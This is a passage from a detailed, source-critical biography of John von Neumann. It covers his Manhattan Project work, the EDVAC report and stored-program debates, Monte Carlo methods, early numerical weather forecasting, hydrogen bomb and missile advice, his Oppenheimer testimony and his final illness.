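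Von Neumann looked at Neddermeyer's tests and argued that a much larger explosive charge would compress the fissile material, so an implosion bomb might need less of it than a gun-type bomb. Lewis (2021) writes in *Trinity by the Numbers* that this argument led the laboratory's leaders to take implosion more seriously. Their early start was lucky, because in the summer of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors contains an isotope that splits spontaneously, which would set off the reaction before a gun could bring the pieces together. The project expected enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945 but enough plutonium for several, so it had to make implosion work.

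An implosion has to converge evenly from all sides, but an explosion naturally spreads outward. Von Neumann, Neddermeyer and James Tuck, a British physicist who had studied shaped charges, proposed explosive lenses, which redirect a blast wave roughly as a glass lens redirects light. The three later filed a patent together. According to Brown and Borovina's *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021), Elizabeth Boggs, a chemist at a laboratory in Pennsylvania, had independently developed a similar lens. George Kistiakowsky's explosives division needed hundreds of experiments to turn the proposal into hardware.

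Some writers also credit von Neumann with the Christy gadget, the core of the bomb that the laboratory tested in July 1945. Robert Christy proposed this solid plutonium core in September 1944 to replace the planned hollow shell. It was less efficient but more likely to work. The claim for von Neumann comes from Ralph Carlisle Smith, who handled the laboratory's patents and wrote that von Neumann had already suggested "solid implosion" in a 1943 patent application.

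Chadwick and Chadwick (2021), in *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?*, found from the patent files that the 1943 application includes a solid component, but in a different and more complex arrangement, and that its main contribution was the large explosive charge. Christy's first draft of the later patent, from 1945, names him alone. Rudolf Peierls, who led Christy's group and did calculations that showed the design was feasible, added "and Peierls" by hand when he reviewed it. In a 1986 interview, Peierls called the design "Christy's idea". Parts of the files are still secret, but Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who were both at Los Alamos, also credited Christy. On this evidence, von Neumann can be credited with the argument for a large charge and a share in the lenses.

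### Computers with names

In 1943 "computer" still meant a person. The laboratory's first computing group consisted of about a dozen volunteers, many of them scientists' wives, who used desk calculators. Mary Frankel led the group, broke each problem into simple steps and wrote out the instructions. The group grew to 25 people, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps.

Implosion needed far more arithmetic than the human computers at Los Alamos could do, so the laboratory ordered IBM punched-card machines, which businesses used for accounting. Each card held some of the numbers for one point in the material. Running the whole deck through about a dozen machine operations advanced the calculation by one time step. When the machines arrived in the spring of 1944, the physicist Richard Feynman raced them against the human computers. The two sides stayed nearly level for two days, but then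 the people tired and the machines pulled ahead.

The first implosion problem took three months. Later ones took about three weeks, partly because the soldiers who ran the machines worked out how to process several problems at once with coloured cards. Von Neumann had proposed the laboratory's first numerical method for implosion, but it worked poorly for strong shocks, as did the method by Peierls that replaced it. On his visits, von Neumann shared an office with Naomi Livesay and Eleanor Ewing, two mathematicians who programmed the machines by rewiring their plugboards and taught him to do the same. Lewis reports that von Neumann had trouble with the timing of parallel operations, and that this put him off parallel calculation in electronic computers.

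### The Target Committee

In the spring of 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, set up a committee to recommend how to use the bomb. The Atomic Heritage Foundation lists von Neumann among the committee's scientists. The minutes of the Target Committee (1945) show that he attended both days of its meeting in Oppenheimer's office on 10 and 11 May. The agenda included the height of the explosion, the weather and the choice of cities.

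Those present recommended Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama and the Kokura arsenal, in that order. They wanted the first use to be spectacular enough for the world to recognise the weapon's importance, and they favoured Kyoto partly because they thought its people were "more apt to appreciate the significance" of such a weapon. They also agreed that any small military target should lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage.

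The minutes attribute no remark or task to von Neumann and give the target list as the recommendation of everyone present, though some later accounts call Kyoto his first choice. He certainly took part in the decision, and the minutes record no objection from him or anyone else. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, later removed Kyoto from the list. On 16 July von Neumann watched the test in the New Mexico desert from the nearest observation point, about nine kilometres from the tower.

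### ENIAC and the First Draft

By then he had found a faster way to calculate. In the summer of 1944 he met Herman Goldstine on a railway platform. Goldstine was a mathematician and the Army's liaison to the Moore School at the University of Pennsylvania, where J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were building ENIAC. This electronic computer had 18,000 vacuum tubes and would do in 30 seconds what took a person with a calculator 20 hours. Within weeks von Neumann was visiting the school, and he became a consultant there.

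ENIAC's electronic memory held only twenty numbers, and each new problem took days of plugging cables and setting switches. The group was already planning a successor, EDVAC, with a memory that Eckert had devised. A train of pulses travelled as sound through a tube of mercury, and electronics at the far end sent the pulses back to the start, so a single mercury tube could hold hundreds of digits with very few vacuum tubes.

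In the spring of 1945 von Neumann wrote *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. He described the machine by what each part does and mostly left out the electronics. For the basic switching elements he used idealised nerve cells, which he took from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. The machine has five main parts:

- The central arithmetic part adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and takes square roots.
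- The central control reads instructions and makes the other parts carry them out, one at a time.
- The memory holds both numbers and instructions, in up to 8,192 "words" of 32 binary digits each.
- The input brings information in from an outside medium, such as punched cards or magnetic tape.
- The output sends results back to that medium.

Suppose word 100 holds 5, word 101 holds 3, and the sum should go into word 102. In a slightly simplified account, the control reads an instruction to fetch word 100, and 5 goes into the arithmetic part's first register, which holds one number. The next instruction fetches word 101. The 5 moves to a second register, and 3 takes its place in the first. The third instruction is to add the two numbers.

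In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. The machine adds one column at a time, starting from the right:

- 1 + 1 is 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1.
- 0 + 1 and the carried 1 make 10, so it again writes 0 and carries 1.
- 1 + 0 and the carried 1 make 10 once more, and the last carry goes in front.

The result is 1000, or 8. A fourth instruction sends it to word 102.

The machine also stores its instructions as words in memory, which makes it a stored-program computer, so a new problem needs no rewiring. One digit in each word marks it as a number or an instruction. If the machine sends a number to a word that holds an instruction, only the address in that instruction changes. A program can therefore change "fetch word 100" to "fetch word 101", then 102, and so on, and add up a list of a thousand numbers by repeating a handful of instructions.

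### Who invented it?

Goldstine had the report typed with von Neumann's name alone on the title page, and from June 1945 he sent copies to people in the United States and Britain. The draft was unfinished, with blanks where references should have gone, so von Neumann may not have expected it to be circulated so widely. Eckert and Mauchly maintained for the rest of their lives that von Neumann had only written up the group's ideas. They had grounds for this, since the mercury memory was Eckert's, and in January 1944, months before von Neumann heard of ENIAC, Eckert had written a memo about storing a calculator's numbers and settings on rotating metal discs.

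The *First Draft* also kept Eckert and Mauchly from patenting the ideas in it. American law gave inventors one year to apply after an idea appeared in print. In April 1947 Army lawyers decided that the *First Draft* counted as a publication. The year had passed, so nobody could patent its contents, including von Neumann, who had submitted his own claim in 1946. Eckert and Mauchly did get a patent on ENIAC, but a federal judge struck it down in 1973. The *First Draft* was one of his grounds, though he also found that they had taken basic ideas from an earlier inventor, John Atanasoff.

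People mean different things by "stored program". In *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, Haigh, Priestley and Rope replace the term with three narrower ideas. The first is hardware with a large, fast memory and few other components. The second is the division of the machine into parts that do one thing at a time. The third is a style of programming that uses numbered memory locations, jumps and instructions that a program can modify.

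Eckert and Mauchly have the better claim to the hardware. The best evidence on the programming is a 23-page manuscript from 1945 in which von Neumann wrote a program for EDVAC to sort data. The American Philosophical Society's *The first stored program for a computer* describes the manuscript and says that all three men contributed to the machine. Arthur Burks, an ENIAC engineer, thought von Neumann's part crucial because he turned a collection of engineering ideas into the first coherent design. Haigh and Priestley (Communications of the ACM, 2020) call the surviving evidence inconclusive. Nobody took minutes recording who first suggested storing instructions and numbers in the same memory, and the idea may have come up in conversation.

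Alan Turing is the other candidate. In 1936 he described an imaginary "universal" machine that could do the work of any other computing machine by reading that machine's description from a tape. Turing was in Princeton from 1936 to 1938, and von Neumann knew him. The physicist Stanley Frankel, quoted in HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing*, recalled von Neumann insisting that "the fundamental conception is owing to Turing". But Frankel was recalling this decades later, and the *First Draft* never mentions Turing. Haigh and Priestley find no solid evidence that von Neumann credited Turing with inspiring EDVAC, although von Neumann admired the universal machine.

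Turing's paper also gives no guidance on how to build anything. The *First Draft* has the same shortcoming, to some extent. Harry Huskey, who drew up EDVAC's first detailed hardware designs, said the draft was no use to him for that work, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. Turing's own computer proposal, which soon followed the *First Draft* and cited it, included circuits, sample programs and a cost estimate.

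### Calculating by chance

ENIAC was finished only after the war. Von Neumann arranged for its first big job, in December 1945, to be a Los Alamos calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The next Los Alamos work on ENIAC used a new method, which Ulam thought of in 1946 while he was ill and playing solitaire. He had tried and failed to calculate the chance of winning a game, and he wondered whether it would be easier to play a hundred games and count the wins.

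The answer is approximate, but its typical error is predictable. If the true chance is 30%, an estimate from a hundred games will typically be off by four or five percentage points. With ten thousand games it will be off by about half a point, because playing a hundred times as many games cuts the error to a tenth. An electronic machine could play that many games in far less time than the years a person would need.

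Ulam saw that the method would also work for neutrons, which wander through a material and collide at random. Von Neumann set out a plan in a letter to Richtmyer on 11 March 1947. The machine would follow one neutron at a time and use a random number to determine the outcome of each collision. If 60% of collisions deflect the neutron, for example, a random number below 0.6 means a deflection. Von Neumann suggested following 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each, which he thought would take ENIAC five hours. Nicholas Metropolis named the method Monte Carlo, after the casino where an uncle of Ulam's liked to gamble.

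Each random number came from squaring the previous one and taking the middle digits. For example, 1234 squared is 01522756, which gives 5227, and 5227 squared is 27321529, which gives 3215. The starting number determines the whole sequence, which sometimes reaches zero and stays there. Von Neumann later joked that anyone who makes random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin".

Klára von Neumann, who worked with Metropolis, did much of the diagramming and coding. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (Sood, Forster et al., 2021) reports that the team spent 32 days in a row in the spring of 1948 installing a new control system on ENIAC, checking the code and running it day and night. Klára lost 15 pounds. Her program had about 840 instructions and included a subroutine, a block of code that several parts of a program can use. She also wrote the report on how the program worked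 and compared programming to "a very amusing and rather intricate jigsaw puzzle".

The new control system let ENIAC run coded instructions without rewiring. *Engineering the Miracle of the ENIAC* credits the conversion more to the machine's users, including a group of programmers under Betty Jean Bartik, than to Eckert and Mauchly. The instructions were set by hand on banks of switches, where a program could read them but not change them. Sood and colleagues' claim that the conversion turned ENIAC into a stored-program computer is therefore true only in a loose sense.

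### Twenty-four hours to forecast a day

In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published an attempt to calculate the weather by hand. He forecast an absurd pressure change of 145 millibars in six hours at one spot in Germany, because small errors in his starting data had produced enormous waves in the calculation. Jule Charney, a meteorologist who joined von Neumann's group at the Institute in 1948, avoided this problem with simplified equations that leave out sound waves and other fast waves and keep only the slow, large-scale motion that matters for weather.

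In March and April 1950 the group tried the simplest version on ENIAC. This version treats the atmosphere as a single layer, in which each parcel of air keeps its total spin (its own plus that of the Earth beneath it) as the wind carries it along. The data were the heights at which the air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly five and a half kilometres up, on a grid of 19 by 16 points covering North America and parts of the oceans around it. The machine used these heights to calculate the wind and the spin. It then calculated the spin one to three hours later, worked out the new heights from it, and repeated the process from there.

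Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and von Neumann published the results later that year. They had made four 24-hour forecasts for days in January and February 1949, when the actual weather was already known. Each forecast took about 24 hours of computing time, just fast enough to keep pace with the weather. Much of that time went on handling some 100,000 punched cards, and they thought a better routine could cut the total to 12 hours. The first forecast was poor. The others predicted much of the broad pattern, which was encouraging for a model that ignored heat, moisture and mountains. The model could not predict rain or temperature. The three thanked Klára von Neumann for teaching them to code for ENIAC and for checking the final program.

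### The IAS computer

The group had used ENIAC because the Institute's own machine wasn't ready. In late 1945, von Neumann had persuaded the Institute to build it. Goldstine joined the project as assistant director, and in 1946 he, Burks and von Neumann published the logical design. Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer, had to turn it into a working machine.

The IAS computer handled all 40 digits of a word at once, which was much faster than handling them one after another, as EDVAC was designed to do. Its memory used a method that Frederic Williams had developed at Manchester. It consisted of 40 cathode-ray tubes, like those in old televisions, each of which stored 1,024 digits as spots of electric charge on its face. Each word had one digit in every tube, so the memory held 1,024 words, or about five kilobytes. The spots faded within a fraction of a second, so the machine constantly rewrote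 them. An addition took 62 millionths of a second and a multiplication 713 millionths.

The machine ran a long hydrogen bomb calculation in the summer of 1951 and was in full operation by June 1952. ENIAC was already programmable, and stored-program computers had been running in Manchester since 1948 and in Cambridge, England, since 1949, so Invention & Technology's *How Von Neumann Showed The Way* is too generous in saying that programmability set the machine apart. The machine's influence came largely from the design reports, which the group sent out freely and did not patent.

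Other laboratories began copying the machine before it was finished. Metropolis based the MANIAC at Los Alamos on it, and IBM drew on it for the 701, its first fully electronic computer. Groups in Illinois, Sweden, Israel and Australia also built versions, as did the RAND Corporation in California, where the builders named theirs JOHNNIAC after von Neumann. Each group changed the design to suit itself, so a program written for one machine would usually not run on another.

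## Nuclear weapons adviser and Atomic Energy Commissioner, 1946–1957

The hydrogen bomb calculation that the IAS computer ran in the summer of 1951 was part of a problem von Neumann had worked on since the war. A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion requires temperatures of many millions of degrees. Edward Teller's original design, which Los Alamos called the Super, used a fission bomb to ignite part of a mass of deuterium, and the burning was supposed to spread through the rest.

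Nobody knew whether fusion burning would spread through thermonuclear fuel. In *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950*, the Los Alamos theorist Mark (1974) explains that burning fuel gains energy from fusion and loses a similar amount to its surroundings. For example, if fusion supplied 100 units of energy and an estimated 95 escaped, the fuel would get hotter and the burning would spread. But if the true loss were 10% higher than estimated, 104.5 units would escape and the burning would die out. A rough estimate therefore could not settle the question, and Mark doubted that even an enormous calculation would.

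The Los Alamos job that ENIAC ran in December 1945 was a first attempt. The machine's memory was far too small for the full problem, so the physicists ran a much simplified version and learned little from it. The laboratory was also short of people, with only eight theorists at the end of 1946, three of them working mainly on fusion. Von Neumann spent about two months a year there from 1946 to 1953. In May 1946 he and the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be a Soviet spy, filed a secret patent application for another way of igniting fusion fuel.

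### The decision to build it

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the General Advisory Committee (GAC), the AEC's panel of scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against speeding up work on the hydrogen bomb. In its report, which Nathanson quotes, the committee warned that using such a weapon would involve "a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians".

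Von Neumann wanted to speed the work up. He and Oppenheimer argued about it at least twice in December 1949, for about half an hour each time, and he described the discussions under oath in 1954. Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, prints that testimony. As von Neumann recalled it, Oppenheimer thought a crash programme would disrupt dependable work on fission bombs for the sake of something that might fail. He also thought that bigger explosions were not proportionately more useful. (The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only as the cube root of its energy, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful reaches ten times as far.)

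Oppenheimer's other arguments were strategic. The United States could probably already "saturate" the Soviet Union with bombs, while the Soviet Union could not yet do the same. If both sides built hydrogen bombs, each could saturate the other and the American lead would disappear. He also argued that this was perhaps the last chance to negotiate disarmament. Von Neumann took it for granted that Oppenheimer had moral objections too, and called his own view on that point "quite hard boiled".

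In January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead with the Super. Ulam and Cornelius Everett then calculated by hand that it would need far more tritium than anyone had planned for. Tritium is a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses more easily, but it has to be made in reactors. A follow-up calculation on ENIAC convinced most people, though not Teller or the Princeton physicist John Wheeler, that there was no practical way to ignite the Super.

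The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* recounts that the solution came in February 1951, when Ulam proposed a two-stage design that compresses the fusion fuel. Teller then worked out how to use radiation from a fission bomb to compress it. Nuclei in dense fuel collide more often, so more of the fuel can burn before the bomb flies apart.

Oppenheimer called a meeting in Princeton to settle the technical programme. In Web of Stories' *November 1, 1952*, Wheeler recalled that he was telling the meeting about his group's calculations, with no results to show, when his colleague Ken Ford tapped at the window with a roll of fresh computer output. Wheeler placed the meeting in May 1951, while von Neumann placed it in June. June is more likely, since von Neumann was speaking only three years after the meeting and Wheeler several decades after. The United States tested the new design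 in the Pacific on 1 November 1952.

### Did computers bring the test forward?

Bochner writes only that "it has been stated" that von Neumann's computer hastened the explosion. Blair's obituary in *Life* magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (1957), says that von Neumann's work with computers sped up the bomb "by months". Neither explains the basis for the claim.

The claim looks weak for the IAS computer itself, which was in full operation only from June 1952, five months before the test. In Web of Stories' *Oppenheimer changes his mind about the H-bomb*, Wheeler said that his group had no machine of its own and turned to IBM in New York, Mauchly's colleagues in Pennsylvania and the National Bureau of Standards.

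The case for electronic computing in general is stronger. It helped to rule out the Super, although Ulam and Everett had already reached that conclusion by hand, and it helped to check the design that replaced it. But *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a chapter of Fitzpatrick's *Igniting The Light Elements* (1998), describes tritium as another bottleneck, which the laboratory recognised later than the shortage of computing. Faster arithmetic also could not have made an unworkable design work. Von Neumann probably did save the project time, through the Monte Carlo method and years of advice as well as through machines, but the claim that he saved it months is a guess.

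### Missiles that could miss

Von Neumann joined the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (GAC) in 1952. The next year the Air Force asked him to lead the Teapot Committee on long-range missiles. The Air Force's planned intercontinental missile, Atlas, was in trouble, partly because its specifications assumed a heavy warhead and required it to land within about 1,500 feet of its target after flying thousands of miles.

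The hydrogen bomb made that accuracy unnecessary. If a 20-kiloton bomb (equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT) wrecks buildings up to a mile away, a one-megaton bomb, fifty times as powerful, wrecks them up to about 3.7 miles away. Physicists also expected hydrogen warheads to become much lighter, so a smaller rocket could carry them. In February 1954 the committee recommended relaxing the accuracy requirement to two or three miles, rethinking the design of Atlas and putting a new technical group in charge of the whole project.

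Blair calls von Neumann the most influential scientific force behind the decision to speed up the missile programme. That may be fair, but the committee had other members, and its case depended on the new warheads. Von Neumann later chaired the advisory committee that oversaw the work, from 1954 to 1957 according to the American Institute of Physics.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the following April a three-man board heard the case. The charges covered his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann, who had supported developing the bomb, testified for Oppenheimer on 27 April.

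He said he had no doubt of Oppenheimer's loyalty or integrity, and that the GAC had given its advice in good faith. Oppenheimer had cooperated after Truman's decision. The Princeton meeting of 1951 would have been an ideal occasion to misdirect the project "by very subtle means", but Oppenheimer had been constructive. As director of the Institute from 1947, he could also have made it hard for von Neumann to work for Los Alamos, but never did.

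The most awkward subject was Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had told Oppenheimer during the war that someone could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he didn't report the approach at once, and he left things out when he did. Von Neumann did not defend this, but argued that scientists in 1943 had no experience of spies and secrecy and were like "little children". He said the story, if true, showed only how long Oppenheimer had taken to adjust to "this Buck Rogers universe", a reference to a science-fiction comic strip. He admitted that before he got used to security rules, he might not have reported such an approach from a friend either.

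Roger Robb, the lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer, asked whether honesty depended on the international situation. Von Neumann replied that it depended on strain, and that "practically everybody will lie under anesthesia". Robb's last question was whether von Neumann had any training as a psychiatrist, which he did not.

The AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance for good that June. Teller had testified against him and lost many friends over it. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that von Neumann remained a friend and understood, "perhaps even" approved of, his testimony. Von Neumann may well have sympathised with Teller, but von Neumann's own sworn answers are much better evidence of what he thought of the charges. When asked directly, he testified that Oppenheimer's present associations did not make Oppenheimer a security risk.

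### Commissioner

Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman who had pressed the case against Oppenheimer, was an old friend of von Neumann's and suggested him for the next vacancy on the commission. President Eisenhower named von Neumann in October 1954. At his Senate hearing, von Neumann described himself as violently anti-Communist and more militaristic than most people. According to Blair, the senators and the Air Force insisted that he keep the chairmanship of the missile committee. Von Neumann took the oath in March 1955, so some accounts date his service from 1954 and others from 1955.

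His work at the AEC included developing reactors and supporting computers at universities, but he had little time for either because he fell ill that summer. Strauss, whom Ulam quotes, wrote that von Neumann "functioned magnificently" until late autumn, and that he could break down a very hard problem so that everyone wondered why they hadn't seen the answer themselves. Strauss was praising a dead friend whom he had chosen for the job, so his account may be generous. But Peierls, in *A Notable Scientific Mind*, a tribute in *The Times*, also wrote that von Neumann kept the respect of people who disagreed with his policies.

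### "Why not today?"

Von Neumann's best-known political remark concerns preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could become a nuclear threat. Blair quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He supposedly added that if someone proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

The remark first appeared in *Life* on 25 February 1957, seventeen days after von Neumann's death. Blair doesn't say who heard it, or where. The obituary also gives von Neumann's age as 54 when he was 53, and wrongly calls him the principal discoverer of implosion. Blair writes that von Neumann wanted to use atomic weapons before the Soviet Union had any, but the remark dates from 1950, the year after the first Soviet test. An attack could still have appealed to him then, while the Soviet arsenal was tiny, but Blair doesn't explain the change.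 Nathanson takes the quotation from Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography, which qualifies it with "reportedly", and traces it back to *Life*, so the later retellings don't add a second witness.

The outlook behind the famous sentence is better documented than the sentence itself. Von Neumann testified in 1954 that he had thought war with Russia likely within ten years. Ulam, who admired his forecasts about the Second World War, wrote that von Neumann afterwards considered another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, and that he "fortunately" proved wrong. Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of history, possibly because of game theory. Von Neumann therefore probably did favour preventive war for a time, as Blair reports, but the sentence cannot be relied on as his exact words.

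Nathanson asks whether von Neumann was evil. He calls von Neumann a "super-hawk" who gave up the idea of a first strike once the Soviet Union could clearly retaliate. But he concludes that there is more than one ethical choice, and that von Neumann chose honourably to work on the hardest political and military problems of his time. Nathanson is judging von Neumann's choice of work, and he leaves open whether the advice was right. If the United States had followed the advice that Blair describes, it would have killed a great many people to prevent a war that did not happen.

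Nathanson also writes, without giving a source, that von Neumann later promoted "Mutual Assured Destruction", the doctrine that neither side will attack if both are certain to be destroyed. The name, at least, came from others. Robert McNamara's Defense Department spoke of "assured destruction" in the 1960s, and the strategist Donald Brennan, a critic of the policy, added "mutual". Von Neumann helped build the missiles and warheads on which the doctrine relied. But in his testimony he attributed to Oppenheimer the argument that each side would soon be able to saturate the other, which Oppenheimer used against the hydrogen bomb.

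Some popular accounts also credit him with coining the word "kiloton", but neither Bochner nor Blair mentions this, and the claim remains unverified without a document from the time.

### Can we survive technology?

Von Neumann set out his broader views in "Can We Survive Technology?", an essay that *Fortune* published in June 1955. He argued that technology had always grown in power and reach, and that societies had coped by spreading into new territory. Now a new technology could affect the whole Earth, leaving nowhere to expand. Nuclear weapons were one example. Another was deliberate climate control, which he expected to become possible within decades and to entangle nations' affairs even more thoroughly. He thought banning dangerous technologies would not work, because the same knowledge has useful and harmful applications and nobody can separate the two in advance. "For progress there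 is no cure," he wrote. He offered no general remedy beyond making a long series of small, correct decisions, which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence.

Ulam recorded a related conversation with von Neumann about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Later writers often quote the line as von Neumann's own, but Ulam was summarising the conversation, and he didn't date it or say which of them used the word. The wording was already in his first draft, which survives with the letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word" of the article.

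### Machines that build themselves

Von Neumann's last large research project was a theory of automata, which was to cover both computers and living things. One question was how a machine could build a copy of itself. It seems a builder must be more complicated than what it builds, since it has to contain both the plans and the tools.

His answer, which he presented in lectures from 1948, starts with a machine A that can build anything from a written description and a machine B that copies descriptions without acting on them. If the pair receives a description of both machines, A follows it and builds a new A and B. B then copies the description and passes the copy to the new pair, which can do the same again. The description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the pair uses it once as instructions and once as text to copy. Living cells use DNA in both ways, but biologists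 learned its structure only in 1953. Burks completed von Neumann's manuscript on the subject and published it in 1966.

The other part of the project concerned the brain. McCulloch and Pitts, whose idealised nerve cells von Neumann had borrowed for the *First Draft*, had shown that a network of such cells can do anything one can describe completely in words. Von Neumann doubted that this would help much with very complicated behaviour. In a passage that Meyer (2020) quotes in *John von Neumann's 1950s Change to Philosopher of Computation*, he suggested that the theorem's value might then lie "in the reverse direction", because the network might be a simpler account of the behaviour than any description in words. He was preparing lectures on computers and the brain for Yale in 1956 but never gave them. Yale published the unfinished text in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*.

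### Illness, death and honours

In the summer of 1955 von Neumann developed pain in his left shoulder. Doctors diagnosed advanced cancer on 2 August, and according to Blair they later traced it to the prostate. He asked the pathologist Shields Warren how to spend his remaining time. Warren told him to stay with the commission as long as he felt up to it, and to start at once on anything scientific he still wanted to say. He worked at the AEC by day and on the Yale lectures in the evening, and later attended some commission meetings in a wheelchair.

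Von Neumann entered Walter Reed Hospital in Washington in March 1956 according to Nathanson, or in April according to Bochner and Blair. An Air Force colonel and eight airmen with top-secret clearance assisted him. On 19 March he wrote to Oppenheimer that he planned to resign from the Institute, probably at the end of the year. Many of its mathematicians disliked his computer and weapons work, and the University of California, Los Angeles had offered him a professorship. Nathanson writes that von Neumann resigned in 1956, but Bochner says that he kept his post until he died.

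Von Neumann had become a Catholic years earlier, in 1930 by Bochner's account, and in the hospital he asked for a priest and returned to the sacraments. His memory failed at times, but one day that autumn, when his brother read Goethe's *Faust* to him in German, von Neumann recited the first lines of the next page each time his brother turned the page. He died on 8 February 1957, aged 53, and is buried in Princeton.

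Bochner dates both the Bôcher Prize and the Gibbs Lecture to 1937. The American Mathematical Society, which awards them, lists the prize under 1938 and the lecture under 1944. Bochner probably confused them with the lectures on continuous geometry that von Neumann gave to the society in 1937. He dates the Medal for Merit, a presidential award for civilians, to 1947, but other accounts give 1946, and only the official citation could settle the date. Von Neumann was president of the society from 1951 to 1953. In 1956 he received the Medal of Freedom from Eisenhower at the White House, the Albert Einstein Commemorative Award, and the AEC's own Enrico Fermi Award, which came with $50,000 tax-free.
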